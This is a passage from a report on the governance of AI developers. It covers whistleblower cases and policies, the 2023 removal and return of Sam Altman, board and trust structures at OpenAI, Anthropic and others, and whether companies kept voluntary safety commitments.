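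The Future of Life Institute's index includes more recent cases at Google. An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind alleges in a UK employment tribunal claim that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired anyone for expressing opinions. William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, alleges in a US lawsuit that his supervisor "blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor for misconduct.

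Victoria Woodall's case is the only one of these known to have reached a tribunal decision. Woodall, a senior member of Google's UK sales staff, reported a manager who had boasted to clients about his swinger lifestyle and shown them a nude photo of his wife. Google sacked the manager for gross misconduct. Woodall later lost her job and claimed that Google had retaliated. Google said the redundancy was part of a normal restructuring. Judge Barry Smith dismissed all three of her claims.

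The manager's sacking suggests that Woodall's report had substance, yet her claim of retaliation failed. An employee can raise a valid concern and later lose their job for another reason. This is a reason to be careful with the OpenAI cases, where nobody independent has heard both sides. Woodall's case had nothing to do with AI safety, however, so it is weak evidence of how Google treats people who object to its models.

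A woman working at Alibaba complained internally that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, got no result, and went public in August 2021. Alibaba fired the manager, and its chief executive promised zero tolerance for harassment. In November it dismissed the woman too, for "spreading false information" and damaging the company's reputation. It also dismissed ten employees who had publicised the case internally. Almost any public complaint damages a company's reputation, so treating that damage as an offence leaves staff little room to complain in public.

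The Future of Life Institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. For Anthropic, it recorded no known incident between its summer 2025 index and June 2026.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen people asked AI companies to change the rules. Platformer counted eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. Their argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

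- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

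The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would protect people who break confidentiality, and a person who wants to publish is a poor judge of whether the other channels have failed. The signatories answered that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. A company could therefore avoid public disclosures by building the channel described in the second principle.

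OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It cited its anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. The signatories wanted an independent recipient for concerns, and a hotline run for the company does not meet that request, because people who distrust management may not trust a channel that management controls.

### Resignations in protest

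Some employees leave before a dispute escalates. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

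Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident contributed to his decision. The Center for AI Safety reported that month that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company reply. His estimate supports part of Coxon's warning, but he did not concede that the companies were acting irresponsibly.

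Alex Turner of Google DeepMind also resigned in protest. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed, Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026.

A resignation is good evidence that a person means what they say because it is a costly signal. It usually means giving up a high salary and unvested equity, which would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. The amount lost depends on the terms of the departure. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by leaving OpenAI in 2024 and refusing its exit agreement. Someone who keeps their vested shares and has another job offer gives up much less.

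Employees who raise concerns sincerely can still be wrong. Coxon's warning about extinction is mainly a judgement about a technology, and outsiders may know as much about it as an Anthropic employee. Insiders can add knowledge of events at the company. When Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An investigator could check that against the company's records. Nobody can check Robinson's word "broken" in the same way, although his job would have given him a close view of how OpenAI prepared its safety reports.

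Companies also can't be compared by counting their public resignations, because a company that tolerates open criticism may have more of them than one where people leave quietly. In a company as large as OpenAI, a handful of protests is weak evidence of what most staff think. Each critic who leaves also makes the remaining staff look a little more united.

### How an internal reporting channel works

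Reporting channels are supposed to catch problems before anyone has to resign. An employee submits a concern by web form, by telephone or to a named officer. Many companies hire an outside firm to run the line so that an employee can exchange messages with an investigator anonymously. Someone in the legal or compliance department then decides whether the report is serious and who should investigate it. If it concerns a senior executive, it should go to the board or an outside lawyer instead of anyone who answers to that executive.

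The investigator collects documents, interviews people and writes a finding. The company decides what to fix, tells the employee who raised the concern as much as it can, and watches for later harm to that employee, such as a poor review or a sudden restructuring. This monitoring is easy to neglect because it may have to continue for a year or more after the case closes.

Anonymity is harder to protect at a frontier developer than at a bank with 50,000 employees. If only six people ran a test, a report that someone hid its result narrows the possible sources to those six, even if the reporting software conceals the sender's name. Access logs may narrow them further. For these employees, confidence that nobody will punish them once they are identified matters more than a promise of anonymity.

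### Good policies and fearful staff

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published scores out of 10 for the companies' written whistleblowing policies, which it assessed on 29 items. The table gives the overall scores and the four items specific to AI safety. The last column covers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
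| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 or less |
| Protects reports of broken safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports of deceived evaluators or suppressed test results | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports of poor risk management or security | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

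The top four have similar overall scores but differ on reports that involve outsiders. OpenAI scored zero for protecting reports about AI risk to outside safety bodies and regulators. Three months later, it dismissed the researchers Korbak and Balesni, who say it objected to their outside contacts. A better policy might not have prevented their dismissals, since they describe working with outsiders rather than reporting OpenAI to them, but it would at least have made clear to staff that some outside contact was legitimate. The zero does not mean that OpenAI forbids such reports, and the company has said that its policy protects the right to go to any government agency.

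Seven of the nine companies scored zero on that item, two years after the Right to Warn signatories had asked for an independent recipient. All nine also scored zero on an item about compliance. The leading companies have written down much of what staff may report but given outsiders little evidence that the system works. The lowest scores need some caution, since a company may have an unpublished internal policy. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publish a policy.

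Even a policy that scored 10 on every item could leave staff afraid to raise concerns. It protects someone who files a report, but the company can dismiss that person months later for a different stated reason, and the employee would have to prove the connection. Staff also hear when a colleague is escorted out of the building, but usually not when a report gets a problem fixed, because those reports tend to stay confidential. They may therefore overestimate the danger of speaking up, even at a company that handles most reports well.

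The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's policy scores reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which Meta has used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Employees who know about both the policy and her case have good reason to give more weight to the case.

The institute therefore assesses reporting culture separately from policy, looking at past cases, restrictive agreements, leaks and safety-related departures. Its standard of good practice includes no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute records no such survey for any of the nine companies. A developer could run one in a week. If an outside firm collected the answers and published them regardless of the outcome, the survey would be better evidence of whether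 staff fear raising concerns than a dismissed researcher's letter or a company's assurance.

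## Can boards and ownership structures hold executives to account?

Employees who distrust their chief executive have to go to the board of directors, which is normally the only body that can dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days later he had returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats.

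### What a board can see for itself

Outside directors typically meet a few times a year and have other jobs. They work from papers that the chief executive's staff prepare, and they question executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, entitles a director to inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, but this helps only directors who know what to ask for.

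If a chief executive reports accurately on nine matters and leaves out a tenth, the directors cannot tell from the reports that anything is missing. They will learn of the tenth only if someone else tells them, and that person probably works for the chief executive. A board can rely less on the chief executive for information by meeting other executives without the chief executive, or by giving the head of safety a direct line to directors.

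Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. McCauley said the company's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the same jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume the facts they hoped to prove. His testimony therefore describes the standard but is not evidence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fell short of it.

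### The directors' case against Altman

OpenAI's board was unusually strong on paper. It ran a nonprofit that had no shareholders and controlled the business. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. Three directors left during 2023, leaving six: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders (McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the outsiders together formed a majority.

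On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They gave the public no example. Altman learned of his removal on a video call five to ten minutes before it took effect.

According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner testified that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns, and that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. The New Yorker later described the resulting dossier as about 70 pages long. The memo on Altman that Musk's lawyers used as an exhibit was 52 pages long, and Sutskever wrote a separate one about Brockman. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of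 setting executives against one another.

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces much of Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025. He said he had thought for at least a year that Altman should go, and had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

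Sutskever had checked very little of the memo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He did not speak to several of the people whose dealings with Altman it described, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo also included a claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has said publicly that the firm did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. Sutskever now calls second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He did not know whether the directors had followed his suggestions about whom to interview.

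One of the more specific charges concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that directors had learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie and gave much the same account. There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview built on technology it already sold, and few people there expected it to matter much. The directors still needed to know about a public launch to supervise it.

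Another charge is about safety review. Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This is probably the strongest of the charges, because Altman spoke to Murati directly and she testified under oath. Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, but adds little. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers, and their messages to him from that week would be the best evidence of whether he did.

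Toner also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has said that he had no financial interest in the fund. Sutskever testified from his own experience that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati similarly described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". McCauley said that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The phrase quoted in the headline of *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) comes from the recorded testimony of a former director who had voted to remove him.

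These witnesses are only partly independent of one another. Murati gave evidence to Sutskever, who passed it to the directors, so much of the memo and much of Murati's testimony are the same evidence. Several witnesses also had motives to criticize Altman. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, and Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role a month before the removal. But Sutskever told the court that he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal of money by damaging the company.

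Altman said in court in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" with the board, that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it. If he is right about his intentions, he did not lie, but that does not fully answer the directors' complaint, which was about candour. A chief executive can fail to be candid through haste or a poor sense of what the board needs to know.

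### Five days in November

Murati became interim chief executive on the Friday. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned within hours. Over the weekend, investors including Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return, but the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company.

Sutskever testified that OpenAI's board also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI less than three years earlier, so many of OpenAI's staff would probably have seen the merger as a takeover.

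On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had announced that day that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The threat was credible because staff could follow Altman to an employer with plenty of money and computing power. By Tuesday night the directors had agreed to Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay.

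Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI and had asked the board for clarity while planning to hire the company's staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement. Both accounts can be true, because an offer to hire everyone puts heavy pressure on a board even without a demand.

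The staff letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Few signatories had seen what the directors had seen, and many had money at stake because a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion might have collapsed. The two main sources of the case against Altman also supported his return. Murati wanted him to stay and pressed directors for a fuller justification, because she feared "the company completely blowing up". Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

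Sutskever regretted the attempt and the damage it did. He told the court he had not wanted OpenAI "to be destroyed", and he called the removal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last resort. In his deposition he said the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and he confirmed that the memo had stated his view at the time. He did not say he had come to believe the memo's charges were false.

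Sutskever also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her position is a defensible reading of the law, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Toner has since said that staff were given a false choice between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company.

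The board had kept its reasons for firing Altman so private that it could not defend them when it needed support. It might have done better to hire an outside lawyer first, put the charges to Altman, and give Murati and other senior executives a written explanation on the day it fired him. This would have risked the leak or counter-campaign that Sutskever feared, but secrecy only postponed the campaign, and the directors had no case prepared when it came.

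### The review that nobody outside could read

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI (2023) said that a committee of Taylor and Summers had chosen the firm and would oversee its work. Both men had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to want the deal to last. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence.

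OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It criticised the old board for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

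WilmerHale found that OpenAI's old board was free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to. That leaves open whether he had misled anyone. The firm also found that the board's announcement had accurately recounted its decision and rationales, which means that the directors did act because they thought Altman had not been candid, though it does not establish that they were right.

The finding on safety is compatible with testimony that Altman misstated facts about safety reviews, because directors can lose confidence in someone's reports about safety without believing that any product is dangerous.

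Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reported that Taylor told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith. When Toner publicly set out her charges two months later, Taylor pointed to the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter.

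It is unclear how much WilmerHale wrote down. OODAloop referred to a report that the lawyers had submitted but OpenAI had not published. The New Yorker found in 2026 that there had been no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings of the committee but no written report.

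OpenAI had reasons for caution. Musk had sued it a week before the summary appeared, witnesses may have spoken in confidence, and publishing a report might have forced the company to give up legal privilege over the lawyers' other work. OpenAI could still have listed the allegations WilmerHale examined and given a conclusion on each, without naming witnesses. Outsiders would then know whether the lawyers had looked into the ChatGPT launch or the claim about the safety board.

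Altman and three new directors joined the board on the day the summary came out. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created the anonymous hotline that it later cited in response to critics. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company until late 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. If she is right, they would depend even more on managers to tell them when a safety report left something out.

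### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article on Altman in The New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters drew on the Sutskever dossier and on memos by Dario Amodei, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some former directors had concluded from such documents that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity. The article also covered subjects beyond the boardroom. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

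The memos date from the time of the events, but they came from people in conflict with Altman who went on to found rival companies. The allegations also vary in seriousness. As an example of Altman pitting people against each other, Sutskever's memo cited Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When questioned, Sutskever said he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, which Sutskever himself thought unfair, though he did not know them precisely. Murati's allegation that Altman told two people opposite things is much more serious.

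### Why the verdict did not settle it

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman replied that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI said Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he controlled it, and was now trying to harm a competitor.

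On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The verdict was not binding, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

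Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

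Even a successful appeal would probably not establish whether Altman deceived his board, because the claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk's lawyers brought up the events of 2023 largely to attack Altman's credibility as a witness, and a jury can disbelieve a witness on one point without deciding the others. The trial's lasting contribution is that witnesses gave accounts under oath that had previously appeared mostly as anonymous quotations in the press.

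### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI has changed its structure since 2023, and its competitors have chosen different structures. The table shows the formal chain of command at the five largest Western developers.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its head | Who chooses those people | What they are entitled to know | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the business | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Company records; the Foundation's safety chair may attend the business's board meetings | Nearly the same people sit on both boards; staff could leave |
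| Anthropic | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for its seats, shareholders for the rest | Directors see company records; the Trust gets notice of major actions | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX | Company records | Musk can replace directors who oppose him |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board | Shareholders, with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes | Directors see company records; shareholders get audited public accounts | The founders can outvote everyone else |
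| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The same as at Alphabet | Zuckerberg is the person they would be dismissing |

### OpenAI after the recapitalisation

In 2019 OpenAI set up its first for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company that limited what investors could earn, at first to 100 times their money, and left anything above the cap to the nonprofit. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general who supervise charities in California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

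The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation without profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions that included the following:

- the Foundation alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them;
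- on safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns;
- the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the business's board but may attend all its meetings;
- within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the business's board;
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

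The conditions on safety go further than anything the 2023 board had in writing. The committee can stop a product without dismissing anyone, so a dispute over one model need not become a fight over who runs the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, hears the same discussions as the business's directors rather than a summary, but he still hears only what managers bring to the meeting.

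The overlap between the boards is a weakness. When the recapitalisation took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the business's board, including Altman. A parent's board is supposed to check whether its subsidiary's directors are doing their job, but these directors would be checking themselves. Two members who don't sit on both boards could raise difficult questions, but the rest of a board of about nine could outvote them.

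The Foundation also has more to lose than the old nonprofit did. A lawyer for Microsoft told the jury in Musk v. Altman that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion. If dismissing the chief executive cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the Foundation would lose $40 billion that it could otherwise have spent on its charitable purpose. Its directors could reasonably hesitate for that reason even if they cared nothing for investors. Schizer, by contrast, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly evaluating what it got in return. When Microsoft's lawyer asked whether there was any part of its mission that the nonprofit could not afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more money.

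Few others can enforce the mission. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, but if the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Users and the public have no such right, so they depend on the attorneys general, who can hold OpenAI to the conditions but have many other charities to supervise.

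### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people who hold no shares in the company. The Trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. That number started at one and was due to rise to a majority of the board as time passed and the company raised money. In 2025 the Trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board.

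The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or block a model. To do either, they would have to replace directors until the board was willing to act, which is slow. The directors they choose also owe duties to the company, not the Trust. Trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. Because they own no shares, they lose no money if the company's value falls, which is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation.

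The trustees are even further from daily events than the directors. Anthropic must notify them before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but it would not have to notify them that an executive had repeatedly made misleading remarks. To learn of that, the trustees would probably need an insider to come to them, as Sutskever went to Toner.

Shareholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic said it wanted a way to correct mistakes in an untested design, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The announcement did not give the percentages, and critics on the forum LessWrong argued in 2024 that, without them, outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any real power. The Trust's power also depends partly on who holds the votes. Google, for example,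 owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights, so the founders and staff had a larger share of the votes than of the equity. Insiders, whom the Trust is meant to check, might therefore easily reach a supermajority that investors never could.

There is no known public dispute between the Trust and Anthropic's management. This may mean that management has behaved well, or that the trustees have not seen much. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. The arrangement has not faced anything like OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave as easily as OpenAI's did.

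### Companies under a founder's control

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. In Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose, later filings by his side still described xAI as a benefit corporation.

The filings were wrong on a fact that xAI could have checked in minutes. This was negligent if the lawyers copied an old description without asking, and deceptive if someone who knew that xAI had dropped its benefit status let the claim stand to make Musk look more faithful to the public than Altman. No published evidence shows deception. The change was legal and probably made little difference to who could restrain Musk, since benefit status would not have given anyone else the power to dismiss him. xAI's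 silence about the change matters more, because recruits and users who had heard in 2023 that the company was legally bound to consider the public good had no reason to look up the Nevada register a year later.

Google and Meta have never claimed such a structure. Both are ordinary listed companies whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Their founders keep control through special shares that carry ten votes each. At Meta, Zuckerberg can remove the directors who could dismiss him. They can advise him or resign, and other shareholders can sue. Investors who accused Meta's leaders of failing to protect users' privacy took them to trial in July 2025, and the two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified.

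DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, so that a single corporation would not control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, therefore answers to Google's chief executive, as other division heads do. DeepMind has no separate body to protect a public mission, but it has an advantage that OpenAI lacked in 2023: Hassabis's superior works full time at the same company, sees its accounts and computing budgets, and does not depend on a quarterly meeting to learn about a product launch.

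Founders or insiders also dominate the Chinese companies whose arrangements are public. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and controls it. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors, so the managers largely choose the board that supervises them. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now has to publish audited accounts and name its independent directors. Mistral is privately held and has published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic about who could remove its chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

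## Do developers keep their public promises?

Most people have no seat on a developer's board and no way to question its executives. They can, however, compare what the company promised with what it did later. Each promise then falls into one of five classes:

- kept: the company did what it said, by the date it gave if it gave one;
- broken: the company failed to do it while the promise still stood;
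- openly revised: the company announced and explained the change before it took effect;
- quietly dropped: the promise disappeared without that explanation;
- too vague to test: no available evidence could show whether the company kept it.

A company that openly revises a promise is being honest, but the revision can still hurt people who relied on the original. A promise gives them little protection if the company withdraws it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

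### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models (red-teaming) and to report publicly what the models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

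*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. The scores are based only on documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

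The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had not signed, so they have no score.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the company scores fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and eleven companies, including Meta, met none. Meta's zero is less concerning because at the time it published the weights of its main models for anyone to download.

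Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as zero, so their scores measure only the fulfilment that companies disclosed. A company with excellent security could score zero because its website didn't mention it, or score a point for describing good security that its staff didn't practise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to report anything to the public, so a zero on the others doesn't show that a company broke its word. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they carry them out.

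Some of the marking was generous. Companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92%. Meta earned the child-protection point because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A few of the commitments were specific enough to check, and some companies kept them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models. Many other commitments were too vague to assess. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but the White House never specified what budget or authority that required. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models could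 argue that the commitments did not yet apply to it.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The same month, OpenAI set up its superalignment team to study the control of very capable AI, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and research teams inside an AI company compete for it.

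OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. Their account fits Jan Leike's public complaint when he left. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

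The New Yorker's investigation of Altman put the team's share at 1–2% of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That share could be consistent with the pledge, which covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then. The pledge would come to 20 units, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company grew fast enough to use 400 units in the first year, the team's five would be 1.25% of the total, and OpenAI would be on schedule.

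One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth. The evidence of a shortfall is therefore weaker than the headline suggests. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three years of the pledge left.

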